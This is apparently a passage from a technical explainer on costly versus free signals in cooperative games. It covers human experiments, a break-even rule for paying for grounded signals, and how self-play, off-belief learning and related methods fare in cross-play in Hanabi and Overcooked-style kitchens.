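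People managed to stop at the same depth here, but the game made the right depth fairly easy to find. Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025) varied the sender's depth directly in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*. They used the Tacit Communication Game, in which a sender moves a token across a grid to the sender's destination, passing through the receiver's. The receiver knows the sender's destination and must work out its own from the path. The pair starts each trial with ten points and loses one for every step in the sender's path.

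The researchers programmed several senders and had 40 people play the receiver with each one for 30 trials. The simplest sender takes the shortest route through the receiver's destination, regardless of how the path looks. A sender that reasons one step further models the receiver as picking at random from the squares on the path, so it visits as few different squares as possible, often by zigzagging. A sender that reasons two steps further models the receiver as comparing the path with shorter ones the sender might have taken. It usually steps into the receiver's destination and straight back out.

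Receivers chose correctly 78% of the time with the two-step sender and significantly less often with the two simpler ones. People took about 3 seconds to respond to the simplest sender, 4.3 seconds to the one-step sender and 1.8 seconds to the two-step sender, so extra reasoning did not help steadily. The one-step sender's routes were probably harder to read than the simplest sender's because they were designed for a receiver who picks at random from a path, which people don't do.

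The experiment also included a sender that doesn't model its partner's thoughts. It assumes that people expect a moving token to keep going straight, and makes the least expected moves it can on the way to the receiver's destination. Receivers were right 67% of the time with it. The researchers call this comparable to the two-step sender, but the difference was a sizeable 11 percentage points, and their Bayesian test gave weak evidence against equal performance. Still, this simple rule achieved most of the two-step sender's accuracy. People usually reason only a few levels deep, so many of them may use rules like this.

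### How easily people do it

People are good at noticing that a movement is a message, whether or not they can easily understand it. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed participants a moving dot, told them it was a person walking, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with somebody watching from above. The further a path was from the shortest route, the more communicative participants found it. The correlation was 0.80 in the first study and 0.87 in a repeat.

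The researchers also explain this with Bayes' rule. An observer considers how likely the movement would be under each ordinary goal the person might have. If it would be unlikely under all of them, a message becomes the better explanation. When the researchers added obstacles that made the same paths look like sensible walking, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale.

Royka and colleagues then filmed a woman making ordinary hand movements, such as wiping her hands, and displaced or repeated versions of them. Participants saw two films and had to choose the one in which she was communicating, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

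| Participants | Chose the displaced movement | Chose the repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 84% | 91% |
| San Borja, a Bolivian town | 61% | 76% |
| Tsimane' | 56% | 63% |

All three groups did better than chance, although the Tsimane' did so only narrowly. The researchers warn that the groups may have understood the task differently. The test was also easy in two ways. Participants had to spot that a movement was a message but not work out what it meant, and the study treated every movement as either practical or communicative, although an action such as putting an onion in a pot can be both.

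Interpreting a message is harder, and success depends heavily on how the sender shapes it. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, had 60 pairs of people play 120 trials each of the grid game, in two samples. When senders stepped into the receiver's destination and out again, receivers found it 87% and 88% of the time. Zigzags worked 63% and 76% of the time. When senders passed through the destination on the way to their own, receivers were right only 42% and 29% of the time. Passing through was the least informative kind of path, and the closest to a cook just getting on with the task. Across all paths, receivers were right about three times in four. These players knew who was sending and that the path contained a message.

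Scott-Phillips and colleagues removed those aids as well. In their game, two players each control a stick figure in a box of four coloured squares. Both can see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour, and their final result is their longest run of successive points. The colours change every round, with at least one always appearing in both boxes. Nobody tells the players who should signal, or that movements can be signals.

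Twelve pairs played for about 43 minutes, averaging roughly 200 rounds. Seven pairs managed to communicate, and their longest runs of consecutive points ranged from 14 to 83. The other five never did, and none scored more than 7 in a row. All 24 people were fluent in a language and already knew what signals were.

Five of the successful pairs built their codes in much the same way. Both players began by going to the same colour, most often red, whenever they had it. This convention passed on no information. Then a player without red would do something odd, such as running back and forth along one side of the box, to mean "no red". The partner noticed and tried another colour. After enough rounds the pair settled on, say, blue as the second choice, and the odd movement came to mean "blue". Codes for the remaining colours followed easily. Pairs did best once they could also answer each other,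 with one player proposing a colour and the other countering with a different one, and the earlier they started, the higher they scored.

To test how much the shared first colour mattered, the researchers ran the game again with 12 new pairs. After a pair scored on a colour, that colour was never available to both players in the next round, so always choosing red was no longer a good strategy. Every code from the first experiment would still have worked, but only two pairs managed to communicate.

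Most of the pairs that failed to develop a code had tried to. Across both experiments, 17 of the 24 pairs included a player who repeated a movement in what looked like an attempt to signal, but only nine of these attempts led to a code. The partner recognised the signal in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the eleven that had none, because a player with no expectation about where the partner should be going can't tell a strange movement from ordinary wandering. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) similarly traces successful communication to two abilities that can exist without it: behaving predictably in a given situation, and having psychological states that are aligned before anyone produces a signal.

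## Deciding when a grounded signal is worth its cost

A sender with a button can spare its partner this guesswork, but the team incurs a penalty for every press. Whether a press is worth the penalty depends mainly on how likely the partner is to understand a signal that carries none.

### The cat-and-dog game

Hu and colleagues study this choice in a game where each player moves once. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog at random, and Bob is behind a barrier and can't see it. Alice can light a bulb on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can instead remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which takes 5 points off the score, or quit, which ends the game with 1 point. If she doesn't quit, Bob either names the pet, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5 points. Both players get the same score. This is the game in which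 Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 disagreed about the light.

Removing the barrier is a grounded signal. The bulb is an arbitrary one with two equally good codes, since a lit bulb can mean cat or dog. These are the average scores:

| | Bob shares Alice's code | Bob uses the opposite code | Either code is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice uses the bulb, Bob guesses | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Alice uses the bulb, Bob quits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
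| Alice removes the barrier, Bob guesses | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alice quits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a partner who shares the code, removing the barrier wastes 5 points. With a stranger it is the best move available. A Bob who has no idea which code Alice uses should quit when he sees the bulb, because 0.5 is better than an average of 0. An Alice who expects this should never use the bulb with him, since she can get 1 point by quitting herself. (Self-play pairs learn a bulb code anyway, while off-belief learning finds the barrier.)

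### The break-even rule

Suppose a right guess earns R points, a wrong one loses R, and the grounded signal costs c. Let p be the probability that the receiver reads the free signal correctly. The free signal then averages pR − (1 − p)R = (2p − 1)R, and the grounded signal earns R − c for certain. Paying is better when

c < 2R(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the average payoff lost to misreading. A misreading turns a gain of R into a loss of R, a difference of 2R, and happens with probability 1 − p. The sender accepts the cost of the grounded signal to protect against this loss.

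In the pet game R is 10 and c is 5, so Alice should remove the barrier whenever p is below 0.75. In the kitchen R is 20 and c is again 5, so the sender should press the button whenever p is below 0.875. The kitchen's threshold is higher because c is the same but a misreading loses twice as many points. If wrong dishes earn 0 instead of losing 20, a misreading loses only 20 points and the threshold falls to 0.75.

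At a first meeting, p is the share of possible partners who use the sender's code. If half of them read broccoli as onion soup, the free signal averages 0, while pressing the button earns 15. Even if four in five read it that way, the free signal averages only 12. A sender should therefore rely on a code with strangers only if it is very common among them.

Agents can easily get this comparison wrong by considering only the payoff when the code works. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that a guaranteed 5 was very safe, but "a potential 10 is much better", leaving out the potential −10. Hayler and colleagues found that the language models they tested were generally reluctant to pay the fee, which pushed them towards a code that their partner might not share.

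The rule compares averages, and two options with the same average can carry different risks. At p = 0.75, the bulb and the barrier both average 5 points, but the bulb loses 10 points in one game out of four and the barrier never does. In an example from Hayler and colleagues, a safe pair of moves always earns 8 points, while a code that works 80% of the time earns either 10 or nothing. They count failures separately from average scores for this reason. A designer who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than achieving good ones should choose the grounded signal even when p is somewhat above the threshold.

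The rule also ignores Alice's option to quit and take 1 point. If Bob can't read the bulb, p is 0.5, and under the rule removing the barrier is worthwhile whenever c is below 10. But removing it leaves the team with 10 − c, which is more than the 1 point from quitting only when c is below 9. The option to quit makes no difference once p is above 0.55, because using the bulb then earns more than 1 point on average.

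### Pressing only for the unexpected order

So far both recipes have been equally likely. Suppose instead that nine orders in ten are for onion soup. Without any button press, a receiver that always makes onion soup averages 16 points per order, 1 more than a team that presses the button every time.

But the sender sees the order before it decides, so it can press only when the order is tomato. The receiver makes onion soup unless the display shows something else. The team earns 20 points on nine orders in ten and 15 on the other, an average of 19.5. The cooks don't need to agree on a code for this, because onion soup is the receiver's best guess when the display is dark, whatever it believes about the sender.

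If the recipes were equally likely, the same trick would halve the number of presses and average 17.5 points. But the receiver would have no reason to prefer onion soup when the display is dark, so the cooks would need a convention about which soup a dark display means.

### Paying once to teach a code

Cooks that work together for a whole episode can learn each other's codes, so a free signal becomes more valuable with each order. The sums below are calculated from the published prices, and nobody has tested them experimentally. They assume that the two recipes are equally likely, that the cooks can deliver N soups in the time available however they communicate, and that the receiver finds out whether each soup was right. They also assume that both cooks expect the sender to use a fixed code with a different signal for each recipe.

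If the sender presses for every order, the team earns 15N points. If the sender uses only the free signal, the receiver has to guess what it means the first time, so the first soup averages 0 points instead of 20. The result shows the receiver which code the sender is using, and the remaining soups earn 20 each. Trial and error therefore loses 20 points once, on average, as much as four presses.

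The sender can also do both on the first order, by putting broccoli on the wall and pressing the button while it is there. The receiver sees broccoli next to a display that shows, for instance, "tomato", and from then on the sender can use the broccoli alone. Doing both lowers the score by 5 points.

| | 1 soup | 4 soups | 8 soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press for every order | 15 | 60 | 120 |
| Learn the code by trial and error | 0 | 60 | 140 |
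| Press once to teach the code | 15 | 75 | 155 |
| Share a code from the start | 20 | 80 | 160 |

The last column is closest to actual play. The self-play cooks that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged 154 points in their simple kitchen with a button, the value of nearly eight soups.

The number of points lost to trial and error depends on whether time or the number of orders is limited. OvercookedV2 keeps an order open after a wrong soup, so a first order that goes wrong still earns 0 points overall. If the cooks had unlimited time and a fixed number of orders, the expected loss would be 10 points. But episodes have a fixed length, so a wrong soup also takes the place of a right one, and the expected loss is 20 points.

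Teaching with the button has two other advantages. First, the receiver needs no information about deliveries, because it can learn what the broccoli meant from the display. Trial and error would need a kitchen with both a button and a success signal, and Gessler and colleagues switch on the signal only in layouts without a button. Second, the sender can choose its code after seeing the first order. Whatever soup is ordered, the sender can put out broccoli to stand for it, which is a clearer lesson than an empty counter. On CoGrid's map of the simple kitchen, there are counters directly above and below the button, so the receiver can see the broccoli and the display together.

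The gap between the two methods widens with the number of recipes. With two recipes, a wrong soup is as informative as a right one. With *n* recipes, a wrong soup rules out only one meaning. The receiver makes (n − 1)/2 wrong soups on average before it understands the first signal, (n − 2)/2 for the second, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/4. Each wrong soup sets the team back 40 points, because it loses 20 instead of gaining 20. Some OvercookedV2 kitchens have four recipes, and trial and error there would lose the team 120 points on average if all four came up. The sender could teach the same code with three presses for 15 points, and the receiver could work out the fourth meaning by elimination.

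### When the lesson doesn't stick

These calculations assume that the sender always follows its code. Suppose instead, as before, that it follows the code nine times in ten. After one lesson, the receiver reads the next signal correctly with probability 0.82, which is below the break-even point of 0.875, so the sender should press the button again. After two lessons, the probability is 0.89 and the free signal is better, but it averages about 15.6 points per soup, only slightly more than the button's 15.

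The receiver may also learn slowly. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a standard model in which both players learn by reinforcement. The receiver's weights for each signal work like an urn of balls, with one colour for each action. It draws a ball to choose an action and, if the action succeeds, adds another of the same colour. If each urn starts with one ball for each of two actions, one success raises the chance of repeating the right action only from 1/2 to 2/3. It takes six successes with the same signal to reach 7/8, the kitchen's break-even point. In an episode of about eight soups, a sender with this partner should keep pressing.

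Finally, both cooks may adapt at once. If the first free signal fails, the receiver may reverse its reading while the sender reverses its code. The second signal then fails too, and this can keep happening. The calculation works only if the sender keeps its code fixed and only the receiver adapts.

Hayler and colleagues tested something similar with a ten-round version of the pet game, in which the players look for the right lever instead of naming a pet. Revealing the answer in every round earns a safe 50 points. If the players instead guess in the first round and keep the code they learn from it, they score 100 or 80 depending on that guess, an average of 90. Alice can do only one thing per round, so she can't reveal the answer and show her signal together, which rules out the 5-point lesson. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 with itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. When the researchers told the models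 to avoid arbitrary conventions, both scored exactly 50, because they avoided the risk of a bad first guess but never learned a code.

Grok's 96 is above 90, probably because two copies of one model tend to agree on their first guess. The researchers also built a version in which a hidden random rule decides which signal Bob sees when Alice presses a given button, so the names of the signals can't help. Grok scored 82 and GPT-5.2 scored 77. Both scores are well above 50, so the models learned a code from results, though less efficiently than the calculation allows.

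Partners did much worse when they came from different models. Hayler and colleagues had five models each write a program to play both roles, then paired programs from different models. These pairs averaged 25 points in the first version, half of what they would have earned by revealing the answer every time. Learning a code over several rounds is therefore better than always revealing the answer only if the partners adjust to each other in compatible ways, which strangers can't take for granted.

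### Costs that are not points

A signal with no point penalty can still slow the team down. If an episode lasts 400 steps, as in CoGrid's version, a team that delivers 7.7 soups spends about 52 steps on each. The button's five-point penalty is worth a quarter of a soup, or about 13 steps. A penalty-free signal that delays every soup by more than 13 steps therefore loses the team more points than the button does.

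Only delays to the soup count against a signal, so there is no penalty for one that the receiver can read while it waits for the pot. But the game doesn't draw the next recipe until the receiver delivers the current soup. By then the pot is empty and the receiver is ready to fetch an ingredient, so it has no idle time to learn the new recipe.

The usefulness of a signal also depends on where the agents stand. On CoGrid's map, the receiver's floor is two cells wide, and it can see the dividing wall only from the nearer column. The ingredients and the delivery station are on the side away from the wall, so after each delivery the receiver has to step towards the wall and back to read any signal, whether broccoli or a lit display. The broccoli stays in place, but the display goes dark after 10 steps. The sender can see as far as the pot but not the floor beyond it, so it can't tell whether its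 partner is looking.

If the receiver misses one press in five and the sender presses again until the receiver sees it, the average penalty rises from 5 to 5/0.8 = 6.25 points, and the break-even point falls from 0.875 to 0.84. The sender also needs empty hands to press, so if it is holding broccoli as a signal, it has to put the broccoli down first.

A delayed reward can make trained agents undervalue the button. Training usually discounts points that arrive later, and Gessler and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step. The team loses 5 points as soon as an agent presses the button but earns the 20 points perhaps 50 steps later, when each is worth 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6 of a point now. The rule for pressing becomes 5 < 0.6 × 40 × (1 − p), and the threshold drops from 0.875 to 0.79. An agent whose partner reads free signals correctly 85% of the time would learn not to press, although pressing would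 raise the team's final score.

Extra rewards during training have the opposite effect. CoGrid gives 3 points for each correct ingredient and 5 for plating the correct soup, and deducts the same amounts for wrong ones. Including delivery, the total is 34 points, gained for a correct soup or lost for a wrong one. Without discounting, this raises the threshold to about 0.93. Whether a trained agent uses the button therefore depends partly on training settings that are not part of the score.

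In Hanabi, each hint uses a turn and one of the eight shared tokens. A player usually needs two hints to know a card completely, one for its colour and one for its number. Two players who play all 25 cards have time for at most 17 discards before the deck runs out. Each discard returns a token, as does playing each of the five 5s, so the team can give at most 8 + 17 + 5 = 30 hints. Two separate hints for every card would take 50, so the team has to use hints that cover several cards at once or conventions that convey more with each hint.

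### Cost as evidence of sincerity

In all of these games, agents incur the cost to gain access to a fact. Economists have mostly studied another role for cost, as evidence that a sender is sincere. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. In its simplest example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, and only its cost matters. One group of workers produces 1 unit and the other produces 2, and a given amount of education costs the first group twice as much as the second.

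Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else, and each year of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers ½. Meeting the requirement raises either group's wage by 1. It costs the less productive workers y, so they won't study if y is above 1. It costs the more productive workers only y/2, so they will study if y is below 2. A requirement of 1.5 years therefore lets employers tell the groups apart, even if education teaches nothing useful, because meeting it would cost the less productive workers more than they would gain.

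Agents with one shared reward have no use for this, because neither gains by misleading the other. Their problem with free signals is that the receiver may not know the code, and charging for the signal doesn't make its meaning any clearer. If the designers removed the display from the button but kept the 5-point price, the button would be an expensive substitute for broccoli. (Unequal message costs can help strangers arrive at the same code, as in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), but there they help to tell messages apart and don't prove honesty.)

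Suppose the sender earns a private commission on every onion soup, whatever the order was. It will signal "onion" every time, so the receiver can learn nothing from a free signal, even if it knows the code. *Issues in Communication Game* states that, in general, free messages are informative only if what the sender wants the receiver to do depends on what the sender knows.

The button still shows the true recipe when interests conflict, but the sender now has a reason to hide it. It will press the button for onion orders and leave the display dark for tomato, so a receiver that knows about the commission can interpret a dark display as a tomato order. This inference depends on the sender's policy, and it fails if the sender didn't see the order or if its share of the fee is larger than the commission.

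A signal's cost can also make it reliable without a display. Suppose the sender earns a commission of 8 points when onion soup was the right dish, 3 when the customer sends the onion soup back, and nothing from tomato soup. If a signal costs the sender 5 points, the sender gains 8 − 5 = 3 by sending it for an onion order and loses 5 − 3 = 2 by sending it for a tomato order, so it will send the signal only when it is true. Any cost between 3 and 8 points would have this effect.

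A receiver with its own information about the sender has less need for costly signals. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who can judge applicants directly, some better than others. Some of the most productive workers then skip the costly education, and better-informed firms hire them anyway.

Costless messages can be useful when agents' interests differ only in part. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) summarises the classic results. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can pass on information even if they bind nobody, and Joseph Farrell showed that they can help players settle on one of several stable outcomes. The usual example is the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if they cooperate but a player that cooperates alone does worst. A message helps because a player that intends to cooperate wants its partner to know.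 In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate is not credible.

Experiments with language models partly support this. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that messages between models affected cooperation less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. But messages didn't reliably help in the Stag Hunt either, and in one condition with natural-language messages, cooperation between mixed pairs fell to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

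*Byzantine Cheap Talk* also studies agents that signal cooperation and then act against it. A button like the one in the kitchen couldn't expose them, because the environment can't reveal an agent's next move before the agent makes it. The kitchen button can display a recipe because the game has already drawn one.

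## Training agents to use a grounded signal

By the break-even rule, a sender should press the button when its partner is likely to misread a free signal. Agents in self-play train with the partner they will be scored with. Once the two have a working code, the chance of a misreading is close to zero, so even a small fee outweighs the benefit of pressing the button.

### Why self-play drops the button

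Early in training, the sender moves mostly at random, so it sometimes presses the button and sometimes leaves broccoli on the wall. Suppose, by chance, 55% of the orders with broccoli on the wall are for onion soup. A receiver that makes onion soup whenever it sees broccoli then averages 0.55 × 20 − 0.45 × 20 = 2 points per dish, which is better than nothing, so it learns to do this. The sender now earns more by putting broccoli out for onion orders, which makes the broccoli a more reliable signal, and the agents reinforce each other's behavior until the code works almost every time. From then on, an order earns 15 points with a button press and 20 without, so the sender learns to stop pressing.

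A lower fee wouldn't change this. Training favors the code over the button at any fee above zero, and removing the fee wouldn't make it favor the button.

Gessler and colleagues replayed episodes and saw cooks trained through self-play communicating by, for example, leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner from another training run, the cooks stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. A receiver trained through self-play may also use the display poorly, because its partner rarely lights it late in training.

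The pet game shows the same thing in a simpler setting. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a barrier, or use a light bulb for free. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play and then matched every Alice with every Bob. All the agents had learned to use the bulb, but they scored 10 points in about half of the pairings and −10 in the others.

### Off-belief learning

Self-play agents learn to interpret each other's habits, which makes the habits useful. Hu and colleagues' method, off-belief learning, prevents agents from learning to do this by using two policies. The *base policy* π₀ is fixed before training starts, and π₁ is the policy that the agents learn. When an agent infers what it can't see, it treats every past action as if π₀ had chosen it. When it predicts an action's outcome, it assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from then on.

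As before, let τ be an agent's own history and *w* one possible complete course of the game so far. The agent's belief is the one it would hold if π₀ had been playing:

B₀(w | τ) = P(w | τ, π₀)

The value of an action *a* averages over this belief:

Q(a | τ) = Σ_w B₀(w | τ) · ( r(w, a) + E[V₁(w′)] )

Here r(w, a) is the immediate reward, w′ is the course of the game one step later, and V₁(w′) is the average total of later rewards if all agents follow π₁ from that point. Those agents will also interpret past actions as π₀'s, including the action that the agent is now considering. The new policy then favours actions with higher values:

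π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | τ) / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly it does so. As T approaches zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

In the pet game, with a random π₀ and a low temperature, the calculation starts from Bob's move. If Bob sees the bulb, he assumes that Alice chose at random, so a cat and a dog remain equally likely and he quits for 0.5 points. If he sees the pet, he names it and earns 10. Alice can then compare her moves given these responses. The last column shows what each move is worth if she instead expects Bob to pick one of his three options at random.

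| Alice's move | Off-belief learning | Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bulb | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | −4.83 |
| Quit | 1 | 1 |

With off-belief learning, Alice removes the barrier, and each of the ten trained Alices scored 5 points with each of the ten Bobs. An Alice trained as a best response to a random partner quits instead. A grounded signal is worth the lost points only if the partner will use it, and a random Bob guesses wrong just as often when he can see the pet. The same would happen in the kitchen, because a cook that moves at random rarely finishes a soup, whatever the display shows.

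This doesn't contradict the Button Game result, where a Bob trained with a random Alice did perfectly. Bob moves last in that game, so he only has to respond to what Alice has already done, whereas a sender also needs a competent partner afterwards.

Hu and colleagues also trained a stack of best responses, each level against the one below. They report that the higher levels went straight to arbitrary bulb codes and never learned to remove the barrier. That is odd, because a Bob who is a best response to a random Alice names a pet he can see, so the next Alice up should earn 5 points by showing it to him. The failure may come from how they trained these agents rather than from the idea of stacking best responses.

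### Why every run should reach the same policy

When π₀ is random, each past action is as likely under an onion order as under a tomato order, so its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves the grounded belief. Any other base policy that ignores private information gives the same result, as long as it takes every action with nonzero probability. Hu and colleagues prove that as T approaches zero, π₁ becomes the best policy available to agents that all rely on grounded beliefs. Such agents can still communicate on purpose, because each expects its partner to make good use of any fact it reveals.

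They also prove that, for a given π₀ and T, there is only one π₁. At the last move of the game, the value of each action depends on the rules and π₀, not on anything the agents have learned, so there is one correct set of values, and the formula turns it into one policy. The values one move earlier depend only on the rules, π₀ and that last-move policy, so they are fixed too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities, so ties don't lead to different policies. In self-play the argument fails at the last move, because the best way to read the bulb depends on how Alice has learned to use it.

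A third proof shows that the new policy's self-play score can fall below the base policy's by at most T/e points for each step of the game, where e is about 2.72. Designers can therefore use π₁ as the base policy for another round and expect the score to hold or improve, within that margin.

### Learning from an imagined past

A computer can calculate all these values exactly for the pet game, but not for Hanabi or a kitchen. One approach is to let π₀ play up to some step, switch to π₁, and learn only from the step where the switch happens. But random play rarely reaches interesting situations. A cook chooses from six actions at each step, so random play produces a given sequence of ten moves about once in 60 million attempts.

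Hu and colleagues instead train a second network, the belief model, on games played by π₀. It takes one agent's history and samples a complete game state consistent with it, with roughly the probability that state would have under π₀. In Hanabi, the only missing information is the player's own hand, so the model samples those cards one at a time, from oldest to newest.

The agents then play real games with the current π₁, and each turn produces one update:

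1. The agent takes an action *a* after its real history τ.
2. The belief model draws an imagined state that fits τ.
3. The program applies *a* to the imagined state too, which gives a reward r₁.
4. The partner answers in the imagined game with its current policy, which gives a reward r₂.
5. The network moves its estimate of Q(a | τ) towards r₁ + r₂ + max_b Q(b | τ′), where τ′ is the agent's history in the imagined game when its next turn comes.

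The real game carries on from the real state, so the agents still practise in the situations that good play reaches.

Suppose the sender in the kitchen happens to put broccoli out only for tomato orders. In the real game, a receiver that makes tomato soup on seeing broccoli is always right. But the belief model draws onion and tomato orders equally often, so in the imagined games the receiver is right half the time and the estimated value of the dish is 0. If the display is lit, every order the model draws should match it, and the estimated value is 20. The receiver therefore learns to use the display and ignore the broccoli, and the sender learns that a press earns 15 points and broccoli earns none.

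Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary self-play agents given the grounded belief as an extra input would still develop conventions, and the input would lose its meaning.

### Results in Hanabi

Hints in Hanabi, like the button, are grounded signals that players must give something up to use. Hu and colleagues trained agents for two-player Hanabi using off-belief learning, with five runs at each level. Level 1 uses a random policy as its base, and each later level uses the policy from the level before.

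| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder (a self-play method) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Stacked best responses, from a random player up | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
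| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents in the first row came from earlier work that used different networks, so the comparison with them is approximate, but a drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is too large for this difference to matter.

Two players can score nearly 21 points out of 25 using literal hints alone, as the level 1 agents did. These agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. For roughly another 28%, they knew only the number, but inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour, as a 1 is when no pile has been started.

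A level-2 player interprets past actions as if a level-1 player had taken them. Level-1 players use hints to share useful facts, so a level-2 player that gets a hint about a card can infer that the card probably matters right now. In a kitchen, a level-1 cook that can see the order and reach the onions would cook the soup that was ordered, so a level-2 partner should read an onion in the pot as evidence that the order is for onion soup. Each higher level therefore restores some implicit communication by adding a step of reasoning. In cross-play, level 2 scored 2.39 points more than level 1, level 3 added another 0.44 and level 4 added only 0.08.

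Extra levels don't help with every partner. With an agent that preferred to hint at colours, the score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With one that preferred numbers, the score peaked at 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46.

Chirra and colleagues later paired the original level-4 agents with newer bots trained on human games, and the pairs scored 19.70. A different version of off-belief learning, trained to level 6, scored 14.92 with the same bots. The two versions use different learning algorithms, so the extra levels may not be the cause of the lower score. Both versions scored between 5 and 6 with a bot that follows the H-Group conventions, although that bot averages 21.05 when it plays with copies of itself.

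### A cheaper method that may refuse to pay

The level-6 version comes from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), where it reached 24.30 in cross-play. The paper's main result was that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could match it with one changed setting.

PPO usually includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Forkel and colleagues raised the bonus's strength, α, well above its usual values and, after training, had each agent always take its most probable action. The average two-player cross-play score in Hanabi rose from 15.45 at α = 0.01 to 24.45 at α = 0.05, almost the same as in self-play. Forkel and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised form of training, a strong enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats symmetrical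 options alike.

Whether agents trained with this method learn to use a grounded signal depends on how many points they lose by sending it. Forkel and colleagues tested the method on versions of the pet game in which removing the barrier lost 3 or 8 points and quitting earned either player 1. Removing the barrier is the best choice with a stranger in both versions, since it leaves 7 points in the first and 2 in the second, more than quitting earns. In the 3-point version, agents trained with a high enough α learned to remove the barrier. In the 8-point version, low values of α produced bulb codes and high values produced an Alice that quit.

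The reason is in the payoffs. Under the entropy bonus, Bob makes each choice with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). At α = 8.1, one of the settings at which the agents learned to pay the lower fee, a Bob who can see the pet names it correctly about 71% of the time, quits 23% of the time and names the wrong animal 6% of the time. He averages 6.7 points. Alice therefore nets 3.7 after paying 3, which is better than quitting, but −1.3 after paying 8, which is worse. This is a milder version of the problem she has when Bob acts at random.

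In off-belief learning, π₁ has the same form, with the temperature T in place of α, and a high T would have the same effect. But off-belief learning doesn't need randomness to keep runs alike, so T can be low and Alice can trust Bob to use what she shows him.

### The two kitchens with a button

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods on the Grounded Coordination layouts, with ten runs of each. State-augmented agents are trained from varied starting states. Other-Play relabels the recipe ingredients at random during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. Fictitious Co-Play varies the training partners.

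| Method | Simple, self-play | Simple, cross-play | Ring, self-play | Ring, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 164 | −12 |
| State-augmented | 156 | −17 | 165 | −16 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 | 121 | −9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 | 86 | 6 |

Two cooks that never deliver anything score 0, and most of these teams did no better than that with strangers. A team that pressed for every order and worked as fast as the self-play cooks would score about 115 in the simple kitchen and 123 in the ring, with any partner that used the display. No method came close to these scores with strangers.

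Cross-play scores varied widely. For agents trained with self-play, the standard deviation in the simple kitchen was 124 points, as would be expected if some pairs had matching codes and others had clashing ones. State augmentation had nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination, but it left a gap of more than 170 points in both of these layouts.

Fictitious Co-Play did best with strangers in the simple kitchen, but it scored only 46 points, little more than two soups. Its training partners are self-play agents, most of which have little use for the button. A best response to them therefore gains little by pressing it or watching the display, much as a best response to a random Bob gains nothing by removing the barrier. The partners' codes also conflict, so the agent can't rely fully on any one of them.

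Chirra and colleagues later added two more methods that train with varied partners. In cross-play, MEP scored 4 in the simple kitchen and 83 in the ring, while GAMMA scored 7 and 17. MEP's 83 matches its self-play score of 82, so its runs were compatible with one another. The layout may partly explain MEP's higher score in the ring. In one of the programs that language models wrote for the same study, the receiver in the ring kitchen walks to a button and presses it when it doesn't know the recipe. Such a receiver can learn the recipe without a competent sender. In the simple kitchen, only the sender can reach the button.

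Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in these kitchens by learning to use the button, but they didn't test it, and nobody appears to have published a result since. The comparison by Chirra and colleagues, dated 30 November 2026, doesn't include off-belief learning, although programs written by language models now press the button sensibly in both layouts.

### What makes it hard to run in a kitchen

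The only published test outside Hanabi had discouraging results. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a card game in which players sort face-down cards into groups by colour. They believe this is the first implementation outside Hanabi. In the nine-card version, level 1 scored 4.0 in self-play and 2.3 in cross-play, and level 5 scored 4.8 and 2.5. Other-Play scored 6.6 and 4.8. One likely reason for the low scores is that hints in Yōkai can show several colours and don't have to be true, so a player that takes them literally learns little. This wouldn't apply to the kitchen button, which always shows the real recipe. The gap between self-play and cross-play at level 1 is more worrying, because in theory all runs should reach the same policy there.

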